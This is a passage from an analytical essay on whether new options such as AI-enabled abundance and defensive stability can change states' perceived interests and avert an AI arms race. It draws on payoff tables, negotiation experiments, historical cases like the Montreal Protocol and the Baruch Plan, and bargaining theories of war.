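In 2018, Rodrik and Sharun Mukand developed part of this account into a theory of elections. *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities* (Ash, Mukand and Rodrik, 2023) includes many of its results and tests the theory on American political advertising. In the model, the deciding voter is poor and does well under the present policy. A rich challenger wants a policy that this voter believes will reduce the voter's own income. If everyone votes only on their perceived economic interests, the challenger loses.

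The challenger can spend money searching for "memes", meaning stories, slogans or symbols that change how the voter sees the policy. A worldview meme persuades him that the policy will benefit him, perhaps because lower taxes on the rich will create jobs. An identity meme makes him care more about something he shares with the challenger, such as race or religion, and less about class. The two kinds can reinforce each other. If the voter takes pleasure in the success of a group that includes rich people, he gets some satisfaction when a policy makes them richer. Greater inequality also gives the rich more to gain from changing his mind, so they spend more on the search.

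Ash and colleagues compared 60,000 television ads from 2000 to 2018 across American localities. Politicians turned more to appeals of this kind where competition from Chinese imports had done the most damage. Republicans in particular ran more ads about abortion and gun rights, and more ads combined abortion and morality with taxes and deficits. The increase came after the job losses of the mid-2000s and did not appear in 2000–2002. Gallup surveys gave no sign that voters' priorities had changed first, so the change seems to have come from the politicians.

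These results support Drexler's mechanism only indirectly. The theory covers changes in preferences and in beliefs about how policies work, but it leaves out the invention of new policies, the one of Rodrik's categories closest to what Drexler has in mind. The advertising data show which ideas politicians supplied, but not whether voters changed their view of their interests as a result. In this model, a false meme, such as an inaccurate story about taxes, also changes the perceived interests of a voter who believes it just as much as a true one would.

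### Drexler's payoff table

Drexler applies the mechanism to an arms race in *Coercive Cooperation*, an AI Prospects essay from May 2025. Each of two great powers can cooperate, by seeking defensive stability, or try to dominate, by seeking offensive superiority. He gives them no moderate policy of deterrence. When AI makes military strength so hard to estimate, he thinks, a state that arms for "peace through strength" will in practice behave like one that wants superiority. His illustrative payoffs, with A's first, are:

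| | B cooperates | B tries to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A tries to dominate** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

If both cooperate, they get security and material abundance. If only one tries to dominate, it wins everything and the other suffers a catastrophe. If both try, they race, and either might win or lose. The payoffs in that case are question marks because no one can know much about the result. Winning is worth only 5 more than cooperating because, in Drexler's view, a larger share of a vast total adds little.

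Drexler then describes how the same table looks to most governments. They strike out mutual cooperation as "not feasible" because they don't believe defences could keep both sides safe. They also strike out the two outcomes in which one side dominates, since no state willingly accepts subordination. That leaves only the race. He finds this odd, because people who expect superintelligent AI to be able to do almost anything seem to assume it couldn't make defence work.

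A government that thinks this way needn't be aggressive. It might much prefer a secure peace to victory, but it will race if it believes that cooperation can only leave it exposed. If its rival has the same preferences and belief, each will see the other arming and may take this as evidence of hostility, even though both would choose the 95 if they thought it was available.

Drexler's remedy is to show that AI could make defensive stability feasible, through large numbers of weapons that can only defend and systems that let each side verify what the other has built. He writes that states with mutual confidence and an informed, rational view of their options would choose to cooperate. The table supports that conclusion only with a further assumption.

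### Why seeing the option is not enough

Suppose A regards the race as an even bet between 100 and −100, and so values it at 0. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by trying to dominate. If B tries to dominate, A gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by racing. A does better by trying to dominate in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 0, when they could have had 95 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both governments know all the payoffs and believe them.

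Even if A is certain that B will cooperate, A can still gain 5 by breaking the agreement. Making the race more frightening doesn't remove this temptation, because A would be exploiting a rival that isn't racing.

Cooperation becomes stable if an attempt to dominate would probably fail. Suppose that B has a probability d of catching A in time to respond, and that the two then race as if both had been trying to dominate from the start. The attempt is worth 100 × (1 − d) + 0 × d to A, which is less than 95 if d is above 5 per cent. Because Drexler's values of 95 and 100 are so close, even poor monitoring could deter a government that sees the race as an even bet.

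A government that expects to win the race is harder to deter. If the race is worth r to A, B can deter A only if its chance of catching A exceeds 5/(100 − r).

| A's chance of winning a race | Value of the race to A | Required chance of catching A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 75% | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 80 | 25% |
| 95% | 90 | 50% |

If A has a 97.5 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth as much to it as cooperation, and no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. A cheater would also have a head start when its rival caught it, so its chance of winning may be higher than in an open race.

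The result also depends on the value of winning. In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler admits that a difference of 5 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." If these satisfactions raised the value of winning to 150 and the race were still worth 0, the required chance of detection would rise from 5 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Even when detection is likely enough to keep two cooperating states from cheating, it may not be enough to get them to start. If B is already trying to dominate, A still does better by racing. There are then two stable results, mutual cooperation and mutual racing, and A has to judge which one B expects. Let c be the probability that B will cooperate. With a race worth 0, A should cooperate only if

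c > (100/95) × (1 − d)

A has to be about 95 per cent sure that B will cooperate when the chance of detection is 10 per cent, about 53 per cent sure when it is 50 per cent, and only 11 per cent sure when it is 90 per cent. Better monitoring therefore deters cheating and reduces the trust each side needs at the beginning.

Drexler recognizes part of this problem. His list of obstacles includes ignorance of the option, the habits of military establishments, and the fear that an adversary will exploit moves towards cooperation, and he says that any path to defensive security must include confidence-building measures. But this makes trust, or a substitute for it, a separate requirement, because a government that understands the option perfectly can still have good reason to race.

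### When interests decide what people notice

So far, governments have overlooked cooperation by mistake, but they may also overlook it because somebody benefits. A general whose career depends on offensive weapons has little reason to look for evidence that defence would work, and a company that sells those weapons has even less. Ash and colleagues grant that economic interests influence which ideas politicians put forward, even though those ideas then change how voters see their interests.

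If this is the usual pattern, the ignorance is partly a result of the conflict, and ending it will take more than publishing a report. Drexler's own account of the buried report on atomically precise fabrication is some evidence for this.

A state contains people with many different interests. A finance ministry that pays for an arms race may welcome an alternative that the air force ignores. Drexler expects that some analysts and officials on each side already favour cooperation. He also expects defence contractors, intelligence agencies and military laboratories to find larger roles in building defences, which would give them less reason to suppress the idea. This is plausible for contractors, who can sell interceptors as well as missiles, but less so for a leader whose popularity depends on having an enemy.

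Rodrik's question about why people bother to argue also bears on this objection. If interests completely determined what people could notice, neither generals nor reformers would gain anything by making a public case. Both make such cases, which suggests that interests bias what people notice but don't fully determine it. But Rodrik leaves open whether we should expect good ideas to drive out bad ones.

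### When the new option is a weapon

A farmer with enough money might also have learned from the surveyor's report that he could drain the whole aquifer from his own side of the boundary. New capabilities seldom add only peaceful options. Drexler relies for defence on a general capacity to design and build things quickly, but that capacity could also produce an attacking force. If it raised A's chance of winning a race from 50 to 90 per cent, B would need a 25 per cent chance of catching A, up from 5 per cent. The same discovery would then have made cooperation possible but harder to maintain.

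It also matters who learns of the option first. Halpern and Rêgo point out that having a technology the enemy doesn't know about can be critical in war, because it allows moves the enemy can't anticipate. A state that understood the new capabilities years before its rival might conclude that it should use them before the rival caught up. If both learn at the same time, neither has this advantage.

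A state may also suspect that its enemy has a move the state can't identify. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a placeholder whose consequences the player can only guess at. They suggest that this suspicion may encourage peace overtures, and that a player who expects to learn of new moves may put off a decision. Drexler would welcome both responses, since a government could become more cautious before it understood what AI made possible. But the same suspicion could frighten a government into attacking while it still thought it could win.

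### When the option does not exist

An actor's perceived options can include things it can't do. If the surveyor is wrong about the water, the farmers' perceived interests will still change as they would if the water were there. They will drop their lawsuit, borrow money for the borehole, and discover the mistake when they drill. A new view of one's interests is therefore not necessarily better than the old one.

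Drexler gives little evidence in this essay that defensive stability exists. In a footnote, he offers what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is an engineered pandemic, which AI might prevent by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere and intervening, even if nothing could stop the disease once it spread. The qualifier "properly positioned" makes the claim hard to disprove, because after any successful attack one could say that the defender's AI had been in the wrong place. Drexler also acknowledges that intervention on this scale immediately suggests dystopian prospects.

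Doubts about whether monitoring is feasible lower the expected chance of catching a cheater. If the technology has a 10 per cent chance of working at all, and a 40 per cent chance of catching a cheater if it does, the overall chance of detection is 4 per cent, just short of the 5 per cent that even an evenly matched rival would require.

Victory may also be an option that governments wrongly believe they have. Drexler tries to remove it by arguing that no state can have justified confidence of winning an AI race. He needs to correct both this belief and the belief that defence is impossible. A government that gave up its hope of certain victory but still thought defence was impossible would keep racing, with less enthusiasm, while one that accepted that defence was possible but still felt sure of winning might cheat.

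The table gives a rough idea of how sure a government should be before it cooperates. Suppose cooperation is worth 95 to the government if defensive stability is real and −100 if it isn't, while racing is worth 0. The government should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that defensive stability is real is above about 51 per cent. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, it should keep racing for now. But if a trial could show whether defensive stability is real before the government had to commit, the trial would be worth up to 28.5.

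## Evidence from negotiation experiments and history

Psychologists can test fairly cleanly whether people revise their aims when they learn of a jointly better option. They can give people a table of points, which fixes what they are trying to achieve, and then see whether new information changes how they bargain. Historical disputes have far higher stakes but lack this control, because preferences, beliefs and power tend to change together.

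### The belief in a fixed pie

In an example from Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation manual, two sisters quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One squeezes her half for juice, and the other uses the peel of hers in a cake. If they had talked about why each wanted the orange, one could have had all the juice and the other all the peel.

Researchers call the sisters' mistake a fixed-pie belief, the assumption that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own. Governments can make it too. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) quotes Floyd Spence, a US congressman, on a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their best interest, and that such a treaty couldn't also be in America's. By the same reasoning, each farmer should reject a borehole the other wants, even if it would benefit them both.

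*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise while bargaining, mostly within the first few minutes, and early learners earned more than late ones.

Some negotiators missed that the two sides had different priorities, so each could concede on the issues it cared less about. Others assumed a conflict on issues where both sides wanted the same thing. Leigh Thompson found this second error in a simulated negotiation over eight issues. The two parties had identical preferences on two of the issues, yet 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of them. Bazerman reports that even the people who did agree often thought they had beaten the other side.

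Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, analysed 32 experiments together and found that lose-lose agreements were pervasive. A lose-lose agreement leaves both parties worse off than another agreement that was readily available. Thompson and Hrebec attribute these agreements in large part to people misjudging the other side's interests. But people sometimes settled for less even when they realised that their interests were compatible. This is a problem for Drexler's fifth premise, since these people saw the better option and didn't take it.

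### What corrects the belief

*Unfixing the fixed-pie* (De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, 2000) tested whether making some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated would weaken their fixed-pie belief. In the first experiment, accountable negotiators gave up more of the belief and reached agreements that were better for both sides. In the second, everyone exchanged the same information and accountable negotiators still revised their beliefs, so having a reason to think carefully helped them make better use of the same facts.

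Explaining to an experimenter how you negotiated is different from answering to voters, though. A minister whose voters think any gain for the enemy is their own loss has a reason to look tough, whatever she privately believes.

Steinel, Abele and De Dreu (2007), in *Effects of Experience and Advice on Process and Performance in Negotiations*, point out that in the work from 2000, seeing their opponent's whole table of points weakened students' fixed-pie beliefs, but few students abandoned them.

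Steinel and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 68 pairs of students in Erlangen, Germany. In one of its two tasks, a union and a management bargained over salary, medical coverage, starting date and contract length. Salary was worth up to 4,000 points to the union and 1,600 to the management, and the reverse was true for medical coverage. On the other two issues, whatever one side gained the other lost. If the pair split the difference on everything, each side got 2,800 points. If the union won on salary, the management won on medical coverage and they split the rest, each got 4,000.

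Some pairs received three tips: don't assume that the other person's gain is your loss, ask what matters most to them, and tell them what matters most to you. Some negotiated twice without any tips, and others negotiated once, read the tips and negotiated again. The table gives the results of each group's last negotiation. Accuracy is 0 for someone who thinks the other side shares their priorities and 1 for someone who judges the other side's priorities correctly.

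| | Joint score, out of 8,000 | Minutes taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 6,550 | 9.5 | 0.43 |
| Advice only | 6,590 | 10.3 | 0.54 |
| Experience, then advice | 7,250 | 5.7 | 0.76 |

Splitting every issue gives a joint score of 5,600, so the first two groups achieved about 40 per cent of the possible improvement on a simple split, and the third group nearly 70 per cent. The advice-only pairs acted on the tips, since 90 per cent of them exchanged some information, compared with about half of the pairs who began without advice, but they didn't score significantly better in a first negotiation. With 20 pairs in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

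Earlier work by Leaf Van Boven and Leigh Thompson, which Steinel and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Students played brokers trading rice and wheat. Those who bargained for five minutes, stopped to read an analysis of the best possible deal and discussed it with their opponent understood the trade-offs best, while those who only read the analysis understood them least. A report describing a better option may therefore do little to help officials understand it if they have never struggled with the problem themselves.

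People's judgement of an option also depends on who proposes it. In 1990, the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans to judge an arms-reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, 56 per cent thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union and 28 per cent thought it favoured both sides equally. When the interviewer implied that it was President Reagan's, those figures were 27 and 45 per cent. Bazerman attributes this to the fixed-pie belief, the assumption that whatever the other side wants must be bad for us. A more generous reading is that a rival's willingness to propose something is evidence about whom it benefits, though weak evidence when both sides could gain.

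In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. High involvement made neutral observers more accurate and partisan observers less accurate. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020) propose in *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* that people who negotiate in larger groups arrive with weaker fixed-pie beliefs than people who negotiate in pairs.

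A more recent result is harder to reconcile with Drexler's argument. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024) studied bargaining over several issues in the laboratory. Good agreements depended on being able to bundle issues into one deal, as the union and the management had to. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain. When there was a lot to gain, it could have the opposite effect, because people took bigger risks and disagreed about what was fair.

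In Drexler's model, bargainers become more cautious as the total grows. Even the large gains in this experiment were small by the standards of governments, and someone who can lose only a payment from an experimenter risks little by gambling. But the result fits Miller's warning about unfair deals, and it's a reason to doubt that a big enough prize makes agreement easy.

The experiments support a modest version of Drexler's mechanism. People overlook joint gains, and some change course when they learn of them, even though what they want hasn't changed. The experiments provide much less evidence about rivals who can hurt each other. A student who reveals her priorities risks losing a few points. Once both sides write down their agreement, it is final, so she needn't worry that the other student will take the salary and then demand the medical coverage too.

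### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s, the American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont wanted to keep selling them. It promised to stop if the science showed a danger to health, but disputed the evidence and campaigned against regulation.

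Governments also disagreed, and each side proposed a measure it had already adopted. The United States had banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred its existing limit on production capacity, which left its manufacturers ample room to grow.

The new option was a set of substitutes for CFCs. DuPont had looked for some in the late 1970s but largely gave up, because they would cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986, it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs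 altogether.

On the face of it, this is what Drexler would predict. DuPont still wanted to make a profit, but it now saw a way to do so without CFCs, so it stopped defending them. The substitutes had been chemically possible for a decade, but they became a commercial option only when a treaty promised to bind DuPont's competitors too. Like the farmers' borehole, they depended on others joining in.

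In the same years, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole (1985), an environmental group sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and American producers feared strict rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company never had much to lose by giving them up.

The timing of DuPont's final decision suggests that the science mattered a great deal. Early in March 1988, the company's chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced the phase-out within days. The substitutes can't have improved much in that time, but the company's belief about the harm from CFCs had changed, and probably also its estimate of what governments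 and courts would do next. Without any substitutes in prospect, though, the same report might well have led to a longer fight.

Poorer countries needed a different inducement. China and India, which expected to make hundreds of millions of refrigerators, stayed out of the treaty at first. In 1990, its members agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did. The fund compensated countries that stood to lose from the treaty. The members had also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out less attractive.

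### The Schuman Plan

After 1945, France wanted to keep German heavy industry weak because Germany had invaded it three times in seventy years, armed with the coal and steel of the Ruhr, in western Germany. France also needed coke from the Ruhr for its steelworks, which were central to its plan to modernise the economy. It pressed for control of the region, and in 1949 the Western allies set up an international authority to decide how much of the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel Germany had to export. They also capped West German steel output at 11.1 million tonnes a year.

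West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted the controls lifted and his country treated as an equal. As long as both governments focused on who controlled the Ruhr, a gain for one was a loss for the other.

Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, proposed a third course in the spring of 1950, and Robert Schuman, the foreign minister, announced it on 9 May. France and Germany would place all their coal and steel production under a common authority that other countries could join. Its decisions would bind both governments, and neither country's mines could charge the other's steelworks more than they charged their own. Schuman said war between the two would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries signed the treaty to create the authority in April 1951.

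France wanted security and coke both before and after the announcement, but it gave up the intermediate goal of holding down German steel production. Adenauer accepted limits on national control that he would have resented from an occupying power, because France was accepting the same limits. Of the four cases, this one best fits Drexler's distinction between underlying preferences and perceived interests.

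It fits less well when one considers France's alternatives. The United States wanted a strong West German economy as a barrier against the Soviet Union, and the British and American foreign ministers were expected to press Schuman for higher German steel production at an upcoming meeting in London. France was losing the power to restrain Germany and needed a substitute. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that the Schuman Plan was created to save Monnet's plan for French industry, which depended on German coke.

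Karl Arnold, who governed the German state that contains the Ruhr, had already publicly suggested something similar at the start of 1949. Sympathy also played a part, a route Rodrik describes as a change in preferences. Schuman had grown up speaking German and, like Adenauer, was a devout Catholic who wanted France and Germany reconciled.

The plan seems to have succeeded because it offered a workable alternative just as the old policy was failing. Arnold's suggestion had failed sixteen months earlier, when France could still hope to keep control of the Ruhr. American troops in Germany also made the experiment much safer for France, because Germany couldn't have attacked even if it had broken its promises.

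The treaty provided for people who stood to lose. Belgium's old, expensive mines couldn't compete in a common market, so the cheaper German and Dutch mines paid a levy to support them for several years.

### Norman Angell and the cost of conquest

In *The Great Illusion*, published in 1910, the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. He said that modern wealth consisted largely of credit and trade, and that an invader who seized it would destroy it. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the resulting panic would ruin German banks and merchants who did business in London. Annexing a province didn't enrich the conqueror's citizens either, because the farms and factories still belonged to the people who lived there.

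Angell cited government bond prices as evidence. Belgium's 3 per cent bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors apparently trusted a small country that couldn't defend itself more than they trusted a great military power, though Germany invaded Belgium four years later.

Angell called war futile. People often say he called it impossible, but he thought it quite likely for as long as governments didn't see that it was futile. His book sold widely, appeared in many languages and won influential admirers in Britain. If the great powers had been preparing to fight over wealth, and only needed to learn that war wouldn't gain them any, the book should have made war less likely.

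The governments that went to war in 1914 mostly had other concerns. Austria-Hungary feared that Serbian nationalism would break up its empire. Germany's generals expected Russia's army to become too strong for them within a few years, and Russia didn't want to abandon Serbia after backing down in an earlier crisis. A minister could agree with Angell completely and still think that war in 1914 was better than war in 1917. The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan had raised much the same objection in 1912, arguing that nations already knew war was unprofitable but fought over what they thought was right.

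The book may instead have failed because the people who decided in July 1914 had never taken it seriously, or because they believed that a short war would cost too little to matter. Its failure is also weaker evidence against Drexler than it seems, because Angell offered no new option. He tried to change beliefs about an old one, conquest, and recommended the peaceful trade that Europe already had. He proposed no arrangement that would have made Austria-Hungary safe from nationalism or Germany safe from Russia.

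In September 1914, when victory looked close, the German chancellor's office drew up a list of war aims that included French iron ore and a customs union under German leadership. Historians still argue about how far German leaders had such aims before the war. If they acquired them only after the early victories, then new options changed how they saw Germany's interests, as Drexler says they can, but made them greedier.

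### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew its monopoly wouldn't last. It wanted to prevent an arms race without giving up its advantage too soon. The Soviet Union wanted to end the monopoly and was already working on its own bomb.

A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential adviser, proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants. Its members didn't think inspectors could police national atomic industries, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. Under their plan, any national plant of that kind would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a country that seized those on its territory would still need a year or more to build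 bombs, giving the others time to respond. The plan was an early attempt at something like defensive stability, and it came with a promise of abundance, since many people then expected atomic energy to transform industry.

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

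Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then set up controls. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

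Neither government changed its aims, and their dispute was close to a textbook commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while America still had bombs, and then trust an authority in which America's friends had a majority. America would have had to destroy its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm against it.

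There may also have been no agreement that both sides would accept. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one for the power and prestige, whatever the Americans did. Some people on the American side were content to make an offer that the Soviet Union would probably refuse. The record isn't enough to tell whether Stalin failed to see the value of international control, saw it but didn't trust it, or preferred to have the bomb. Drexler's remedy would help only in the first case and, with good enough verification, in the second.

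### When a new option changed policy

In both favourable cases, the old policy was becoming harder to continue. DuPont expected regulation and France was losing its hold on the Ruhr, so each compared the new option with something worse than the present. By contrast, the Soviet Union in 1946 could still build a bomb, and the powers of 1914 could still mobilise. This suggests that a better option changes policy most easily when the existing policy is already failing. The "hard shove" that Drexler expects from reality would also make existing policies harder to continue, but the discovery of a better option would then be only part of the reason policy changed.

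In both favourable cases, the option had also existed for some time. DuPont had studied substitutes years before it wanted them, and Arnold had suggested pooling the Ruhr's industry before France was interested. This partly supports Drexler's view that analysts should prepare alternatives in advance, even if nobody in power is listening yet. Monnet had a few weeks before the London meeting, which would have been very little time to invent the idea and persuade two governments to accept it.

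Moving first was also more dangerous in some cases than in others. If the Montreal Protocol had failed, DuPont would have lost some sales. If Germany had cheated on coal and steel, American soldiers would still have been on its soil. A mistake about the Baruch Plan might have left either side defenceless against atomic bombs. The parties to the two agreements that succeeded could also put them into effect gradually, while watching each other's factories and prices.

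Four cases can't show how often new options change policy, especially when two are well-known successes and two are well-known failures. They're also a poor guide to a thousandfold expansion. CFCs were a minor product even for DuPont. Income per head in western Europe rose about two and a half times between 1950 and 1973, which was extraordinary by earlier standards, and hardly anyone in 1950 foresaw it. Even if people had foreseen that growth, the break-even risk in the earlier bet between sharing and grabbing would still have been about 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a thousandfold total.

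Drexler could say that this is why the evidence is so mixed, and that much larger gains would have a much stronger effect. That may be true, but no historical case tests it. The nearest is probably the Baruch Plan, because people in 1946 expected enormous benefits from atomic energy. The American and Soviet governments argued about who would disarm first, who would inspect whom and who could veto a punishment, and spent very little time on how to share those benefits.

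## Why shared gains may not prevent conflict

War destroys lives and property, so before any war there ought to be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than they can expect to be after fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders so often fail to reach one. His question matters for Drexler's argument because rivals already share a gain from peace, since they keep what war would destroy, and many wars have happened anyway.

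Suppose two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning the $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. The range of acceptable deals is wider if the states dislike risk, and wider still if war would also endanger a great expansion of resources. But acceptable deals exist even without that expansion, and the states' difficulty is finding one or trusting each other to keep it.

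### Bluffs, lotteries and broken promises

If each state in this example is sure it will win, each values war at $80 and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two fully rational states with the same information would agree about the odds, so each must know something the other doesn't. Sharing that information is difficult because a state gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says.

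Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces in north-east Asia and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians thought Japan too weak to attack and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan might have changed their minds by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work. A larger prize would not have solved this problem, because it would also have given each side more to gain by bluffing.

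Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that ignorance can't fully explain war. Civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned how strong and determined the other is. Britain became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as it grew more certain of what he wanted.

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because the thing at stake can't be divided. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but doubts that it often does, since states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Powell goes further and treats a war over an indivisible prize as a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction. Two governments could, in principle, draw lots for a holy hill. But the loser would still have an army and a reason to ignore the result, so the obstacle is that neither government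 can commit in advance to accepting it.

Commitment problems are most serious when power is shifting. If the farmers' shared pump stood on one farmer's land, he could promise to split the water equally, then demand three-quarters once the other had paid for half the borehole. The other farmer might therefore prefer to stay in court. Similarly, a declining state may attack to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack. In 1914, Russia could have promised to leave Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army had grown.

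### How growth can make war more attractive

A two-period example shows what economic growth does to this problem. D, a declining power, and R, a rising one, divide a total of 1 now and G later. War would destroy a fifth of everything in both periods, and the winner would take the rest. D would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a war later with probability only 0.3. R can't bind itself today, so later it will give D only what D could expect to win by fighting. If D is indifferent to risk, attacking now is worth

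0.7 × 0.8 × (1 + G) = 0.56 + 0.56G

Even if R gives D the whole of today's total to prevent an attack, peace is worth at most

1 + 0.3 × 0.8 × G = 1 + 0.24G

D therefore attacks once G exceeds about 1.4.

| Later total (G) | Peace, at best | Attack, if growth continues | Attack, if war ends the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 6.16 | 1.12 |
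| 1,000 | 241 | 561 | 1.12 |

D keeps the peace when there is no growth, but with a thousandfold expansion, attacking is worth more than twice as much as peace for D. The richer future therefore makes war more likely. Nearly all the value lies in the future, and R has nothing today that is valuable enough to make up for a promise D doesn't believe.

The last column assumes that war also ends the growth, which leaves the later total at 1 before damage. Peace is then better for any G above 0.5, and its advantage increases with G. If war might not end the growth, then at a total of 1,000, D prefers peace only if it thinks there is more than a 57 per cent chance that war would end it. A campaign to sabotage R's data centres might not be that likely to end the growth.

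The threshold of 1.4 is low partly because R later keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell instead asks whether D would attack even if R later kept only what it could win by fighting. That would be 0.56G, leaving 0.44G for D, and D would then attack only if G exceeded about 3.7. However large G became, D would have no reason to attack unless its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. In Powell's general result, bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the amount the two sides save by avoiding war.

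Risk aversion has two opposite effects in this example. Suppose D and R both have logarithmic utility in each period, and the loser of a war keeps a tenth of what survives. G then doesn't affect D's decision, because growth adds ln G to D's utility whether or not it fights. D will accept peace if it gets at least nine-tenths of today's total, and R would rather concede that than fight. But if the loser keeps only a hundredth of what survives, D attacks, whatever the value of G. D fears a war now, but it would fear a later war at worse odds even more, and R could exploit that fear to push D down to about 3 per cent of the later total. D would have no reason to attack if R were more generous.

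Under Drexler's model of utility, growth doesn't make a preventive war more tempting, and it makes one less tempting only if the war would endanger that growth.

R can sometimes solve the problem by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. If R led in AI, it could share computing power or technology, but this would reassure D only if R couldn't later cut off D's access.

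### The dispute over relative gains

D worries about R's growth because R can turn wealth into military strength. Around 1990, political scientists argued about how often such worries prevent cooperation. Joseph Grieco held in 1988 that states judge a deal partly by the gap between their own gain and their partner's. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. If a deal brings A 300 and B 700, it is worth 300 − 400k to A, which refuses it if k is above 0.75. Multiplying both gains by ten leaves that threshold unchanged. On Grieco's formula, a larger total doesn't make an unequal deal any more acceptable.

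The formula also counts against Drexler's proposal to make everyone richer while keeping relative wealth the same. If B is twice as rich as A and both become a thousand times richer, the gap also grows a thousandfold, and A objects if k is above 1. Measured in logarithms, both have gained equally. The ratio of their wealth is probably a better guide to who would win a war than the absolute gap.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are many, two states that cooperate both gain on the rest, and a state that refuses to cooperate falls behind. His argument gives less reason to expect cooperation in an AI race that governments see mainly as a contest between the United States and China.

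Powell argued in the same year that states needn't care about relative position for its own sake. They worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them in a war, and worry much less when an attacker would lose more by fighting than it could gain. Grieco in effect treats concern about relative gains as one of a state's underlying preferences, while Powell treats it as a perceived interest, which a change in military technology could alter. Powell's version gives much more support to Drexler's argument that new options can change interests.

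CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, applies similar reasoning to the United States. Under the strategy of restraint it recommends, a rival's lead in AI matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. Lonergan and Jensen think nuclear deterrence keeps the country safe, so they do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat.

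But AI might weaken that deterrence. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find, and the United States is still building a class of them that it expects to use for decades. If a rival could find them all, a lead that had seemed harmless would matter a great deal.

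### The security dilemma

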